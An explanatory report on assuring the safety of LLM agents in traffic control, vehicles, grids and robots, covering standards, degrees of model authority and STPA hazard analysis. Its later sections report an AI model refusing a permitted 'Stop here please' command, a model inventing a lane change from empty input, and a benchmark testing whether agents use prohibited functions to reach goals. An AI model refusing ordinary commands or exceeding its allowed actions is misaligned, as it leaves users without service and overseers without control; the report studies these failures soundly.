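# Assuring the safety of LLM agents in smart cities, vehicles and other autonomous systems

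## Language-model agents, physical systems and safety assurance

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large collections of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. An LLM agent is software in which such a model chooses an action, carries it out through tools or machines, and uses the result to choose the next action. Many agents work only with documents and code, but researchers and companies are now also trying them in traffic control, power grids, vehicles, robots and drones. This connects them to operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. A wrong action there can injure people or cut off an essential service, and is often irreversible.

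Safety assurance means showing, with reasoning and evidence that other people can examine, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers developed most of its methods for relays, valves and programs written line by line by people. Any city, carmaker or grid operator that wants to use an LLM faces the practical question of whether the same methods can support confidence in a system that contains one.

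### The agent's cycle

In an invented example, a city's traffic agent reads data from detectors and cameras at the junctions, along with messages typed by ambulance dispatchers. When an ambulance needs a clear route, the agent changes the signal timings along it. One evening a dispatcher writes, "Ambulance 7 leaving Mill Street for the General, cardiac, need a clear run."

That message is the instruction. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, combines it with the agent's standing orders, the latest readings and a list of available tools, and passes all of this to the model as text. The model produces a plan, such as holding longer greens at four junctions on Harbour Road. It then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and its settings, for example to extend the northbound green at junction 12 by twenty seconds. The model can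 only produce text, so ordinary program code in the harness reads the call and sends the command to the city's signal system. The result, such as a confirmation, an error or a new queue count, is the observation. The harness appends it to the text, and the model runs again to choose the next step.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same loop behind most agent designs: the agent observes, reasons, acts and updates its memory. The paper adds that, unlike with a single question to a chatbot, errors can build up from one pass to the next and some actions are irreversible. If the traffic agent misreads the destination on its first pass, every later pass starts from a text that contains the mistake.

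The model also depends on how the harness describes the street. *Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* (2025) reproduces a prompt for a signal-control agent in which a lane appears as a row of counts, with four vehicles queuing and three more approaching in the middle third of the lane. Counts like these may not show a car that has broken down across the junction, in which case the model can't take it into account.

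A tool's report of success is weak evidence too. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper by the group Grid Robotics, separates four questions an agent must settle after each call: whether the system accepted the request, whether execution has ended, whether the intended physical effect holds, and whether that effect satisfies what the user wanted. A robot's grasping routine can return "success" while the cup is still on the shelf. The signal system in the example may confirm all four signal changes while the ambulance is stuck behind a delivery van.

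The model's slowness limits what it can control directly. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, one of today's most capable general models may take from several seconds to tens of seconds per decision, while the low-level loops that keep a robot stable run roughly 50 to 1,000 times a second. Some designers therefore place the model above a faster conventional controller. In *Virtual Traffic Police*, Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) do this for traffic signals, in a design they tested in simulation. Their LLM reads the time, place and type of an incident and adjusts parameters such as the flow a lane can carry, and an established algorithm then computes the timings. In *SIGMA* (2026), the LLM only turns an emergency instruction into sixteen yes-or-no flags that mark which movements through a junction need priority, and a separate controller makes the signal decision. The invented agent resembles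 these research designs more than any system in service. In *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found no sustained routine deployment among the 42 groups of transport studies they reviewed.

### Models that output movement

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a vision-language-action model (VLA) as a system that takes images and natural-language instructions as inputs and directly generates control commands. The definition excludes models that only select from a set of pre-trained skills. A text model that calls tools, by contrast, usually works through functions that engineers have already written. According to *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), a VLA receives the instruction and camera images at each time step, sometimes with readings from the robot's joints. It returns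 a list of numbers, such as the velocity of each joint and the movement of the gripper. In a vehicle, the output may be a trajectory for the next few seconds.

One way to get such numbers out of a language model is to treat them as words. Developers commonly divide the range of each dimension of movement into 256 bins. The open-source model OpenVLA replaces the 256 least-used entries in its language model's vocabulary with these bins, according to *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Predicting the next movement is then the same computation as predicting the next word. Many robots combine a reasoning model with a VLA, as in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025).

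The difference affects how anyone can check the output. An engineer or a simple program can compare "junction 12, northbound green, twenty seconds longer" with a written rule. A list of joint velocities means little without the positions of the arm and the people near it.

### Hazards, safe states and the meaning of "safe"

Safety engineers use "hazard", "risk" and "safety" in narrow senses. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Suppose the traffic agent lengthens the green lights for the ambulance and leaves a pedestrian phase too short for people to finish crossing. The hazard exists even if nobody is crossing and nobody gets hurt. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes IEC 61508, a general standard from which many industries have derived their own. Its overview of the standard,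 IEC (2022), defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so a safe system can still carry some risk. The overview ties the tolerable level to the current values of society.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?*, a manufacturer's guide, uses an electric motor as an example. A sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat is part of functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not part of functional safety, because it does not detect overheating or respond to it.

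The cut-out is a safety function, which is a function that reaches or keeps a safe state when a particular hazard arises. Engineers specify such functions precisely. In IEC's example, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from rupturing. A comparable function in the invented city might hold the pedestrian phase at nine seconds whenever a requested timing would make it shorter. An integrity level grades how dependable the function must be.

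Some of these definitions fit LLM agents better than others. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the wording of the main vehicle standards. In ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, hazards come from malfunctioning behaviour. Koopman and Widen observe that this implicitly treats a system as safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. SOTIF better describes an LLM that misreads a dispatcher's message, because the code has usually run correctly and still produced a wrong answer.

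Safety claims also need to specify the conditions they cover. The operational design domain (ODD), a term from vehicle automation, is the set of conditions that engineers design a system for and in which they claim it operates safely. For other transport systems, Sabir and colleagues propose an "operational envelope" that lists, among other things, the area, the weather and traffic, the permitted actions, the tolerable delay in the data, and the versions of the model and its tools. A human driver or pilot normally keeps a machine within such limits. Koopman and Widen argue that without a human, the system has to recognise by itself that it has left them, which machine learning does poorly. If the training data held too few people in yellow clothing, the model may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person.

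A fallback is the simpler mode or safe state to which the system switches when a check fails. In *SIGMA*, if the LLM gives no usable output, all the priority flags go to zero and the controller continues with queue and waiting-time data. Fallbacks can also do damage. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that stopped to avoid a crash and then obstructed emergency vehicles. San Francisco's responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxi interference, a count that later rose to 74, although nobody definitively linked any of them to a person being harmed. A traffic agent that reverts to ordinary timings while the ambulance is halfway down Harbour Road could cause the same kind of delay.

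### Security, assurance and certification

itemis' *functional safety*, a software company's glossary entry, separates safety from security by direction: safety protects the environment from the system, and security protects the system from the environment. If the traffic agent misunderstands a genuine message, that is a safety problem. If someone forges a message, that is a security problem, and it can end in the same hazard. Work on one side can also disturb the other, since a security patch may alter the timing of the software it repairs.

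Assurance means grounds for confidence. Developers often present these grounds as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product meets set requirements, and good grounds for confidence do not oblige the body to approve the product. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes this explicit in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which gives applicants an early view of what EASA may expect but does not guarantee final approval. Issue 02 of the guidance leaves generative AI based on LLMs to later issues.

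### Four expectations under strain

Assessors of conventional safety software look for specified behaviour, traceable development, repeatable results and controlled change.

Specified behaviour means that engineers write down what the software must do for each class of input, and testers check the software against that specification. IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in which the primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of cases and in design and implementation in 15%. The sample is small and comes from chemical and petroleum plants and machinery, where inputs are mostly sensor values. The traffic agent's input is open-ended, because dispatchers can type abbreviations, street nicknames, two requests at once, or a correction to an earlier message. Wei and colleagues use an LLM because real incidents are far more varied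 than anyone can list in advance, which also means that nobody can write out the correct response to each one. Having a model write the specification does not yet solve the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas and Nowroozi, 2026) reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the right meaning. Engineers can still specify limits, such as the shortest acceptable pedestrian phase, even where they cannot specify the best action.

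Traceability lets an assessor follow a requirement through the design to the code and test, and back. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) lists it among the things for which ISO 26262 and DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, require structured evidence. An assessor cannot trace a requirement through an LLM in this way, because the model's general knowledge comes largely from web-scale training on text, images and code, and no line of code gives ambulances priority. The model's developer selected the training material, and the organisation that builds the model into a traffic system usually cannot inspect it. EASA's "learning assurance" adapts the conventional development cycle to components that learn from data, and its guidance includes establishing that the training data are correct and complete. A company that trains a small network on runway images can do this, but a city that rents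 access to a general-purpose model has very little evidence to show an assessor.

Repeatability is what gives a passed test its value: the same input should produce the same output next week. An LLM instead computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. In the notation of Wei and colleagues, slightly expanded, the probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is a product over its tokens:

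P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

The model samples each token based on the ones before it, so an unlikely token near the start can change the rest of the reply. Suppose the model names the right junction with probability 0.98. A single test would very probably pass, but a thousand dispatches would produce about twenty wrong junctions. Developers can remove this randomness by setting the software to always choose the most probable token. Even then, two dispatchers who phrase the same request differently may get different answers.

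Controlled change means that engineers assess each modification before it goes live. In the British study, changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of the failures, so this concern predates machine learning. With a hosted LLM, the supplier can also replace, adjust or withdraw the model on its own schedule, which can change the agent's behaviour even though the city has altered nothing. Some designs also change themselves. The one by Wei and colleagues includes a component that keeps updating the database of traffic knowledge the LLM uses, so the agent running a month later differs slightly from the one that was tested. A city can require a fixed version in its contract, or run a model with published weights on its own servers and freeze it. Either step restores some control over change, but the city then misses the supplier's later corrections, and the training data remain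 as hard to inspect as before.

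## How much control the model is given

The traffic agent in the invented city changes signal timings itself. The same model could be given less control and only summarise last month's ambulance journeys for a planning meeting, or more control and switch the lamps directly. A safety engineer needs different evidence for each job, because each leaves a different amount of conventional software and a different number of people between a wrong output and its effect on traffic.

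Most published designs give the model one of five degrees of authority: offline analysis, advice to an operator, planning that conventional software executes, adjusting the parameters of an established controller, and direct closed-loop control. A single product can combine several.

### Offline analysis and advice

In offline analysis the model receives recorded material, such as logs, crash reports or a written specification, and returns a document, a classification or code. No machine depends on an immediate answer, so the analysis can take hours. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Karim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which LLMs judged the severity of crashes from written accounts, a task where an error distorts a statistic. The researchers reworded labels such as "Fatal accident" because the models' safety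 training interfered with the task.

Other offline outputs are installed in the machinery itself. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of LLMs in networked control, gives the example of LLM4PLC, a research system that writes programs for the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. That code may later run in a fast loop without human supervision, but engineers can verify it by classical methods before they install it. The model plays no part once the code is running, so the assessor needs much less evidence about the model than about the program.

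An advisory system receives live data and a question, and returns an answer that a person can use or ignore. It can take as long as the operator can wait, perhaps a minute for a maintenance query and a few seconds during a blackout. TransitGPT, for example, answers questions about public-transport data by writing and running small programs. Sabir and colleagues report that it got 74% of tasks right with GPT-4o and 84% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that a version with retries raised this to 90% and 93%. Response times ranged from 12.5 to 20.7 seconds. Even at 93%, about one answer in fourteen is wrong, though both models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better.

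Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* that an LLM writes correct and incorrect numbers with the same confidence, so a grid operator cannot tell which are correct without rerunning the calculation. They propose a "solver-grounded" design, in which the model interprets the request and chooses the tools, a trusted power-system program computes every number, and a separate check compares the result with physical and operating limits before the operator sees it.

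In their own test on electric-vehicle charging, an agent that called an optimisation program matched the best possible schedule. A model that wrote the schedule unaided left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered. A second agent, which tries to fix violations of operating limits after a grid loses a component, repaired only 17 of 39 cases. If the model sets up the wrong case, even a better solver can return a feasible answer about the wrong substation. An assessor of an advisory system would therefore want evidence about the data, how the model translates requests for the solver, and whether the operator can notice a mistake in time.

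### Plans and controller settings

A planning model receives a goal, a description of the situation and a list of available actions. It returns a sequence of steps, which conventional programs carry out. SayCan, a robot planner that Du and Chan discuss, checks the LLM's proposals against a learned estimate of what the robot can do at that moment and passes on only the feasible skills. LaMPilot, a driving system tested in simulation, writes short programs from a fixed set of manoeuvres. The plan usually has to arrive within seconds, before the current step ends.

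Steps that are safe on their own can be unsafe together here. In the invented city, holding the green on Harbour Road is harmless, and so is closing a lane on the bypass for repairs, but doing both at once may leave a second ambulance with no clear route. Besides assuring each step, the assessor has to consider the order of the steps, the conditions each one depends on, and the state of the street if the plan stops halfway.

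With the fourth degree the model no longer issues steps. An established controller runs all the time, and the model only changes its settings. In slightly simplified form, Du and Chan write this as

u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(tₖ)), for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ₊₁

Here x is the measured state of the machine, u is the command it receives, and κ is a conventional control law. The model supplies θ, a set of numerical settings such as target speed or following gap, occasionally, at times t₁, t₂ and so on. The controller uses the last θ until a new one arrives, so it keeps running on the old settings if a call to the model fails.

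This arrangement is attractive because existing theory applies to it. If the model's settings are wrong by δ, and a change in the settings alters the command by at most L times as much, then the command is wrong by at most L × ‖δ‖. Control engineers have long had methods for showing that a well-designed loop stays near its target under a disturbance of limited size.

The argument needs a limit on δ, but Du and Chan concede that no current method reliably provides one, because an LLM stays confident when it is wrong. They call their result a design template, not a theorem. A designer can impose a limit by clamping every setting to an approved range. That keeps the loop stable, but a stable loop can still be dangerous. For example, a truck travelling at 25 metres per second should stay two seconds, or 50 metres, behind the vehicle in front. If the model sets the gap to half a second, the controller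 will hold the truck steadily at 12.5 metres. The approved range therefore has to be safe in every condition where the model may use it, including ice. Du and Chan add that hardly anyone has analysed what happens when an LLM keeps switching a controller between modes. Badly timed switching can make the system unstable even if each mode is stable on its own.

### Direct control and response times

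In direct closed-loop control, the model repeatedly receives the latest observations and outputs the next action itself. Vision-language-action models work this way, and Du and Chan find essentially no formal guarantees for RT-2, one of the best-known examples. Because there is no established controller to correct a bad choice, the assurance has to cover every action in every situation within the operational design domain. In practice, designers add an action gate or a similar filter, and much of the assurance then depends on that component.

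A model can control some systems directly even if it responds slowly. LLMLight chooses the next phase of a traffic signal in a simulator, and in another study GPT-4o regulated the climate of a test greenhouse. Whether a model is fast enough depends on how its response time compares with the period of the loop, the interval at which the controller must issue a new command. TransitGPT's fastest response time was 12.5 seconds. In that time, a robot's stabilising loop, which has a period of 1 to 20 milliseconds, would run between 625 and 12,500 times, and a car at 50 km/h would travel about 174 metres. A traffic signal with a ninety-second cycle could wait that long, and the climate in a greenhouse would barely change.

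Du and Chan treat the model's slowness as a familiar engineering problem, since networked controllers already cope with late and lost messages. A slow answer resembles a delayed sensor reading, because it describes the world as it was when the call began. A failed call resembles a lost packet. A hallucination (a plausible but false output) fits the analogy less well, because the controller can detect a missing message but accepts a wrong one as valid. Faster models would shorten the delay but would not address hallucinations.

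### The Purdue model

Industrial engineers describe where software sits in a plant using the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels, from the sensors up to the offices. Nine security agencies from seven countries use the model in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). This report adds the examples from the invented city.

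| Level | What it contains | In the invented city | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Vehicle detectors, signal lamps | Source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | The cabinet at junction 12 | Small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Software for the Harbour Road junctions | Early warning of equipment faults |
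| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | The traffic control centre and its data archive | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Office systems and reports | LLMs and agents for workflow and data analysis |

According to CISA, predictive machine learning is typically used at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. CISA also advises against letting LLMs make safety decisions in OT. The hypothetical traffic agent departs from this pattern because it reads typed messages and then changes the timings in a level 1 cabinet.

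A Purdue model level describes where software runs, which is only a rough guide to how much control it has. A read-only assistant in a level 3 control centre may have less influence than a level 4 office model if an engineer loads that model's weekly timing plan without checking it. The levels fit cars and drones poorly because one machine carries the sensors, the controllers and the model.

### What two surveys found about capability and guarantees

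Sabir and colleagues examined how well researchers had tested transport systems with different amounts of authority. They drew on 91 sources, up to 3 August 2026, and grouped the primary studies into 42 families so that several papers on one system count once. They gave each family two grades, one for what the model does and one for where researchers tested it.

On the capability scale, a C0 model only perceives, predicts or explains. A C1 model gives advice that someone else carries out, and a C2 model carries out a bounded action, real or virtual. A model reaches C3 only if the observed result of an action changes one of its later decisions. The validation scale starts at E0, a concept without tests. E1 means testing on fixed or recorded data, E2 testing in a simulation that responds to the system's actions, and E3 a controlled trial in a real environment. E4 is sustained routine operation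 with documented outcomes, monitoring and incident handling. A separate descriptor records authority from A0 (none) to A3 (repeated action within defined limits), but it does not distinguish a plan from a controller setting or a direct command.

Fourteen families reach C3, and researchers tested 13 of those only in simulation. The review's domain figures add up to 21 families at E1, 20 at E2, one at E3 and none at E4. No family has substantial evidence about robustness and failures. Of the 14 most capable families, 11 raise high concern about authority, safety and governance. The grades come from a single author-led process with AI assistance. A repeat check reproduced 40 of 42 capability labels and 37 of 42 validation labels, which shows consistency but not independent agreement.

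The review also found little evidence that the LLM improves signal control. None of the four families on signals and public transport separates the LLM's contribution from that of the surrounding software. Sabir and colleagues propose running four versions under identical conditions: the specialist system alone, the LLM alone, the LLM directing the specialist system, and that combination with independent checks and a fallback. Until someone does this, they would keep hard limits, low-level control and final authority with specialist software or accountable people, and use the LLM to interpret, explain and coordinate.

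Du and Chan cover a wider field, including networks, power systems and robot teams. They cite more than 160 works but do not say how many studies they reviewed or claim to be complete. They rate methods on five dimensions: the kind of intelligence, the strength of the guarantee, awareness of the network, the model's role, and the timescale. The model's role is the most useful dimension, and they reduce it to three categories. In Category A, the LLM works at design time and engineers verify its output before use. In Category B, it supervises a certified controller by planning or changing settings. In Category C, it drives the actions itself. Guarantees weaken from A to C, from proof for LLM4PLC to runtime checks for SayCan and almost nothing formal for RT-2.

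This trade-off follows partly from the definitions, because a method belongs in Category A only if classical verification covers its output. The survey also does not compare one task and one model across all three categories, and it attributes the pattern to what engineers can currently prove, not to a permanent barrier. One of its examples, SwarmGPT, shows a way to loosen the trade-off. An LLM proposes paths for a group of drones, and an optimisation program corrects them to prevent collisions. The guarantee comes from the optimisation program, so it does not depend on how much freedom the LLM has. This works when engineers can write the danger down as a rule, such as a minimum distance between drones. It would not prevent an LLM from sending an ambulance by a safe route to the wrong hospital.

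### What is in service

Waymo's robotaxis, which are in routine public use, have a language component in their driving system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two parts that feed a common decoder. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The other is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini to interpret rare scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane is clear, this model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. The decoder generates trajectories, and a separate onboard layer verifies them. Waymo (2026) still assigns real-time control to sensor fusion and slower reasoning to vision-language models.

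According to Waymo, the language component influences the car's trajectory but does not control the car alone. This design is more cautious than that of EMMA, an earlier research model. Waymo's *Introducing EMMA* (2024) lists obstacles to using EMMA as a standalone driver, including its lack of lidar and radar input, its speed and the difficulty of verifying its intermediate steps. The current full-size models are also too large for real-time use in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour. An assessor would need tests of the student models, since evidence about the large models does not automatically apply to them.

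Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports that the fleet had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, and Waymo claims a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. Both figures come from the company. They describe the whole vehicle, so they cannot show how much the language component contributes or what risk it adds. The 2025 post gives no figure for how often that component changes the car's path.

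The other systems are much further from routine service. In the only transport study that Sabir and colleagues place at E3, a multimodal model gave high-level instructions to a real vehicle under controlled conditions. The study reported no long-term safety outcomes or incident rates. Rojas and colleagues write that agentic skills are barely used in power-grid engineering that requires verified calculation. Du and Chan's robot and drone examples include physical machines, but only as demonstrations.

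| System | Status | What the model decides | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxi | Product | Contributes to trajectories that a separate layer verifies | Waymo, the supplier |
| LLM-guided driving | Controlled real-world trial | High-level instructions to a conventional controller | Sabir and colleagues |
| LLMLight traffic signals | Simulation | The next signal phase | Sabir and colleagues |
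| TransitGPT | Offline test | Answers only; the user acts | Sabir and colleagues |
| Grid contingency agent | Computer case study | Proposed repairs, which trusted software checks | Rojas and colleagues, its developers |
| LLM-to-drone interface | Hardware demonstration | Which flight functions to call | Du and Chan |
| GPT-4o greenhouse control | Physical test site | Climate control, directly | Du and Chan |

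Published research probably misses some commercial activity. Sabir and colleagues searched public reports in English and expect private industrial evaluations to be under-represented, so their count does not rule out an unpublished pilot in a traffic centre, a control room or a production car. Al-Refai and colleagues find a related gap between benchmarks and the demands of real operation in power, vehicles, computing and communications. Readers also can't tell from an announcement that a carmaker has "put an LLM in the car" whether the model sets the cabin temperature or the following distance.

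## From hazards to testable safety requirements

Once engineers know which decisions a model makes, they can work out how each one could hurt someone. Many established methods trace chains of failures, such as a stuck relay that leaves a lamp dark, and can miss errors like a misread message.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a loss of control over the system, whether or not any component failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of an aircraft that brakes automatically after landing. When the anti-skid function pulses the brakes, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero. The brake computer may then register the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI systems, in which a loss can occur even when every component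 in a control loop operates properly.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

An STPA begins with losses, the outcomes that the people affected want to avoid. Analysts ask what each group values and define a corresponding loss. In the invented city, pedestrians and drivers value their lives, so the first loss (L-1) is death or injury on the road. Patients value prompt treatment, so L-2 is harm from a late ambulance. Everyone else wants to get home, so L-3 is a long street blockage.

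The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to these losses in the worst conditions:

- H-1: Conflicting traffic flows have green at the same time (L-1).
- H-2: A pedestrian phase is too short for people to finish crossing (L-1).
- H-3: An ambulance on an emergency call has no clear route (L-2).
- H-4: Traffic stays blocked after an emergency has passed (L-2, L-3).

The handbook limits hazards to states of the whole system and leaves their causes for later, because naming a cause this early makes analysts overlook others. "The model hallucinates" is a cause, so it does not belong on this list. Negating each hazard gives a constraint, such as "conflicting traffic flows never have a green light at the same time".

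In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. The dispatcher instructs the agent, the agent sends timings to the cabinet at junction 12, and the cabinet switches the lamps. Queue counts travel back up. Each controller has a process model, its current beliefs about the thing it controls. For the agent, these beliefs come from the text in its prompt and whatever the LLM infers from that text.

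The drawing alone can expose a flaw. If it shows that the agent receives queue counts but never the ambulance's position, the agent has no way to determine when to end the longer green. The handbook also warns that an arrow in the drawing does not mean the command will be obeyed. This warning applies to an LLM agent because the model may not follow the commands in its standing orders.

### Four forms of unsafe action

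The third step is to check each command for the four ways it can be unsafe, which the handbook calls a provably complete list. The table does this for the agent's command to change the timings at junction 12, using invented figures.

| Form | Unsafe action | Hazard | Constraint on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves the timings alone when an ambulance is approaching a long queue | H-3 | Request a longer green within 5 seconds of a valid dispatch |
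| Given wrongly | The agent cuts the pedestrian phase to five seconds when people are waiting to cross | H-2 | Never request a pedestrian phase under nine seconds |
| Given at the wrong time | The agent starts the longer green after the ambulance is already stuck in the queue | H-3 | Start at least 40 seconds before the expected arrival |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent ends the longer green before the ambulance has passed, or holds it for minutes afterwards | H-3, H-4 | Hold until the ambulance has passed, then release within 10 seconds |

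Each entry describes the true state of the street. It would be a mistake to write "when the agent wrongly believes the crossing is empty", because that belief is only one possible cause of the action. An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard already exists. The cabinet may reject a five-second pedestrian phase, but STPA assumes the worst case, in which that protection fails.

The same analysis applies to people who supervise the system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses a software engineer who can shut down a deployed AI model. The engineer could leave an unresponsive model running, shut down one that is working normally, wait to shut it down until it has refused several commands, or shut it down before it is clear that anything is wrong. The traffic operator's button for restoring ordinary timings needs a similar row, because pressing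 it during an ambulance run could cause H-3.

Engineers who use an LLM tool to help with hazard analysis need to examine that tool too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and finds hazards that include unlogged calls to the model, results attributed to different model versions, and a report emailed before validation errors are resolved.

### Why an LLM agent might act unsafely

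The fourth step is to look for causal scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could occur or why a correct one might have no effect. Some are ordinary, such as a detector failing or the network losing the command. LLMs add others, and some experimental evidence supports them.

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested Talk2Drive, open-source software that transcribes a driver's speech and has an LLM choose a script to move the vehicle. They spoke 30 commands into a laptop for each of four models. They meant to show that certain failures can happen, and the test is far too small to show how often. The models' makers have also released newer models since.

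In one failure, GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to "Stop here please" by saying it could not assist with that request, while the other three models stopped. A traffic agent could similarly refuse to extend a green light if a dispatcher's description of a shooting triggered the model's safety training.

Late answers were another problem. Three models took 1.8 to 3.7 seconds on average from speech to command. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons before it answers, averaged 17.5 seconds for the LLM stage alone and once took 103 seconds, during which an ambulance at 50 km/h would travel about 1.4 kilometres.

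The models also misread instructions. When the driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed but ignored the lane change. When the driver said "Please speed up", all four models changed to the left lane. The simple keyword rule used for comparison did the same, so this error may lie in the software's design and not in the LLMs.

In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, the transcription of the "slow down" command was empty, and the model still ordered a lane change to the left. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) uses the term "hallucinated actions" for cases where an agent makes up details when it should ask or stop. Similarly, if the detector at junction 14 stops sending data, an LLM traffic agent might assume the road is empty. Conventional software can also fall back on a wrong default value, but an engineer can find that default in the code.

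Finally, an agent may achieve its goal by means nobody intended. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests for this by offering agents a prohibited function that achieves the same immediate result as the permitted one. If the traffic agent can also issue a maintenance command that sets a whole junction to flashing amber, that might clear the queue ahead of the ambulance faster than a longer green would, but it would also remove the pedestrian phase. Analysts using STPA will catch this only if they list every command the agent can issue, including those they don't expect it to use.

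Nobody can be sure that such a list of causes is complete. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps, but no structure will list every way a model can misread a sentence. This is a good reason to put firm limits on the action itself. A nine-second minimum in the cabinet protects pedestrians whether the model misread a message, invented a reading or found a shortcut.

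### Requirements a machine can check

"Conflicting flows never have green together" is easy to turn into logic. Let C be the list of conflicting pairs of flows at a junction, and let Gᵢ(t) be true when flow i has green at time t. The requirement is then

for every time t and every pair (i, j) in C: not (Gᵢ(t) and Gⱼ(t))

A junction with eight flows has only 28 pairs of flows, so a program can check every proposed timing plan before it takes effect. Engineers still have to fill in C correctly, but they can do that once, from a drawing of the junction.

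A program can't check a requirement as vague as "treat pedestrians fairly". It could mean that nobody waits longer than 90 seconds, that people wait equally long in every district, or that the crossing outside a care home gets more time than the others. These definitions can conflict, since extra time outside the care home may lengthen the wait at the next crossing. The council should choose the definition because the choice is political, and a program can then check whichever one it chooses.

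*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns a hazard into testable requirements for an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent moves a meeting because of a medical appointment and reveals the appointment to colleagues. STPA first gives a plain-language requirement that emails about a change shall contain only essential details. An LLM can interpret that requirement, but nobody can verify that it always will. The paper therefore rewrites it as a rule about data, under which no email may contain anything private to someone other than its recipient. A second rule, about order, requires one email to every participant directly after each change. Software outside the agent would enforce both rules.

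The idea was tested in Alloy, a language for logical models, whose analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyser quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The test covered only a model of the tools, and the enforcement software was still at the planning stage.

The rules also depend on correct labels. If the calendar wrongly marks the appointment as public, the email passes the check. Similarly, a program can check that the traffic agent lengthens green lights only along the ambulance's route, provided the program gets the route from a reliable source. If the LLM extracts the route from the dispatcher's message and misreads it, the program checks against the wrong route.

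### Known and unknown scenarios

Some harm comes from situations that no analyst has thought of. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers these explicitly. Engineers look for functional insufficiencies (gaps in the specification or limits in what the technology can do) and for the triggering conditions under which these lead to dangerous behaviour. They sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether the system handles them safely.

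| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Testers tried "Ambulance 7 to the General", and the agent chose the right junctions | Testers found that the agent confuses the General with the Children's General |
| Unknown | Nobody has tried a message in Welsh, but the agent would handle it | Nobody has tried "same as last night but not over the bridge", and the agent would use the bridge |

Engineers remove known unsafe scenarios by changing the system's design or restricting its use. They search for unknown ones through analysis, testing and trial operation. According to Koopman and Widen, the aim is to reduce the unknown unsafe scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains, and the standard assumes that developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment.

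That presumption is already hard to meet on public roads. With an LLM, a known scenario can also become unknown again when the supplier replaces the model.

### Why language resists an ODD

An operational design domain (ODD) limits how many scenarios engineers have to consider. For vehicles, it is usually a set of measurable ranges, which *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes as a space with one dimension for each parameter. For example, ISO 34503, the classification that *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) draws on, grades rain in millimetres per hour. Even with such ranges, nobody can list every driving situation, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, but a rain gauge can at least show whether the car is within its rainfall limit.

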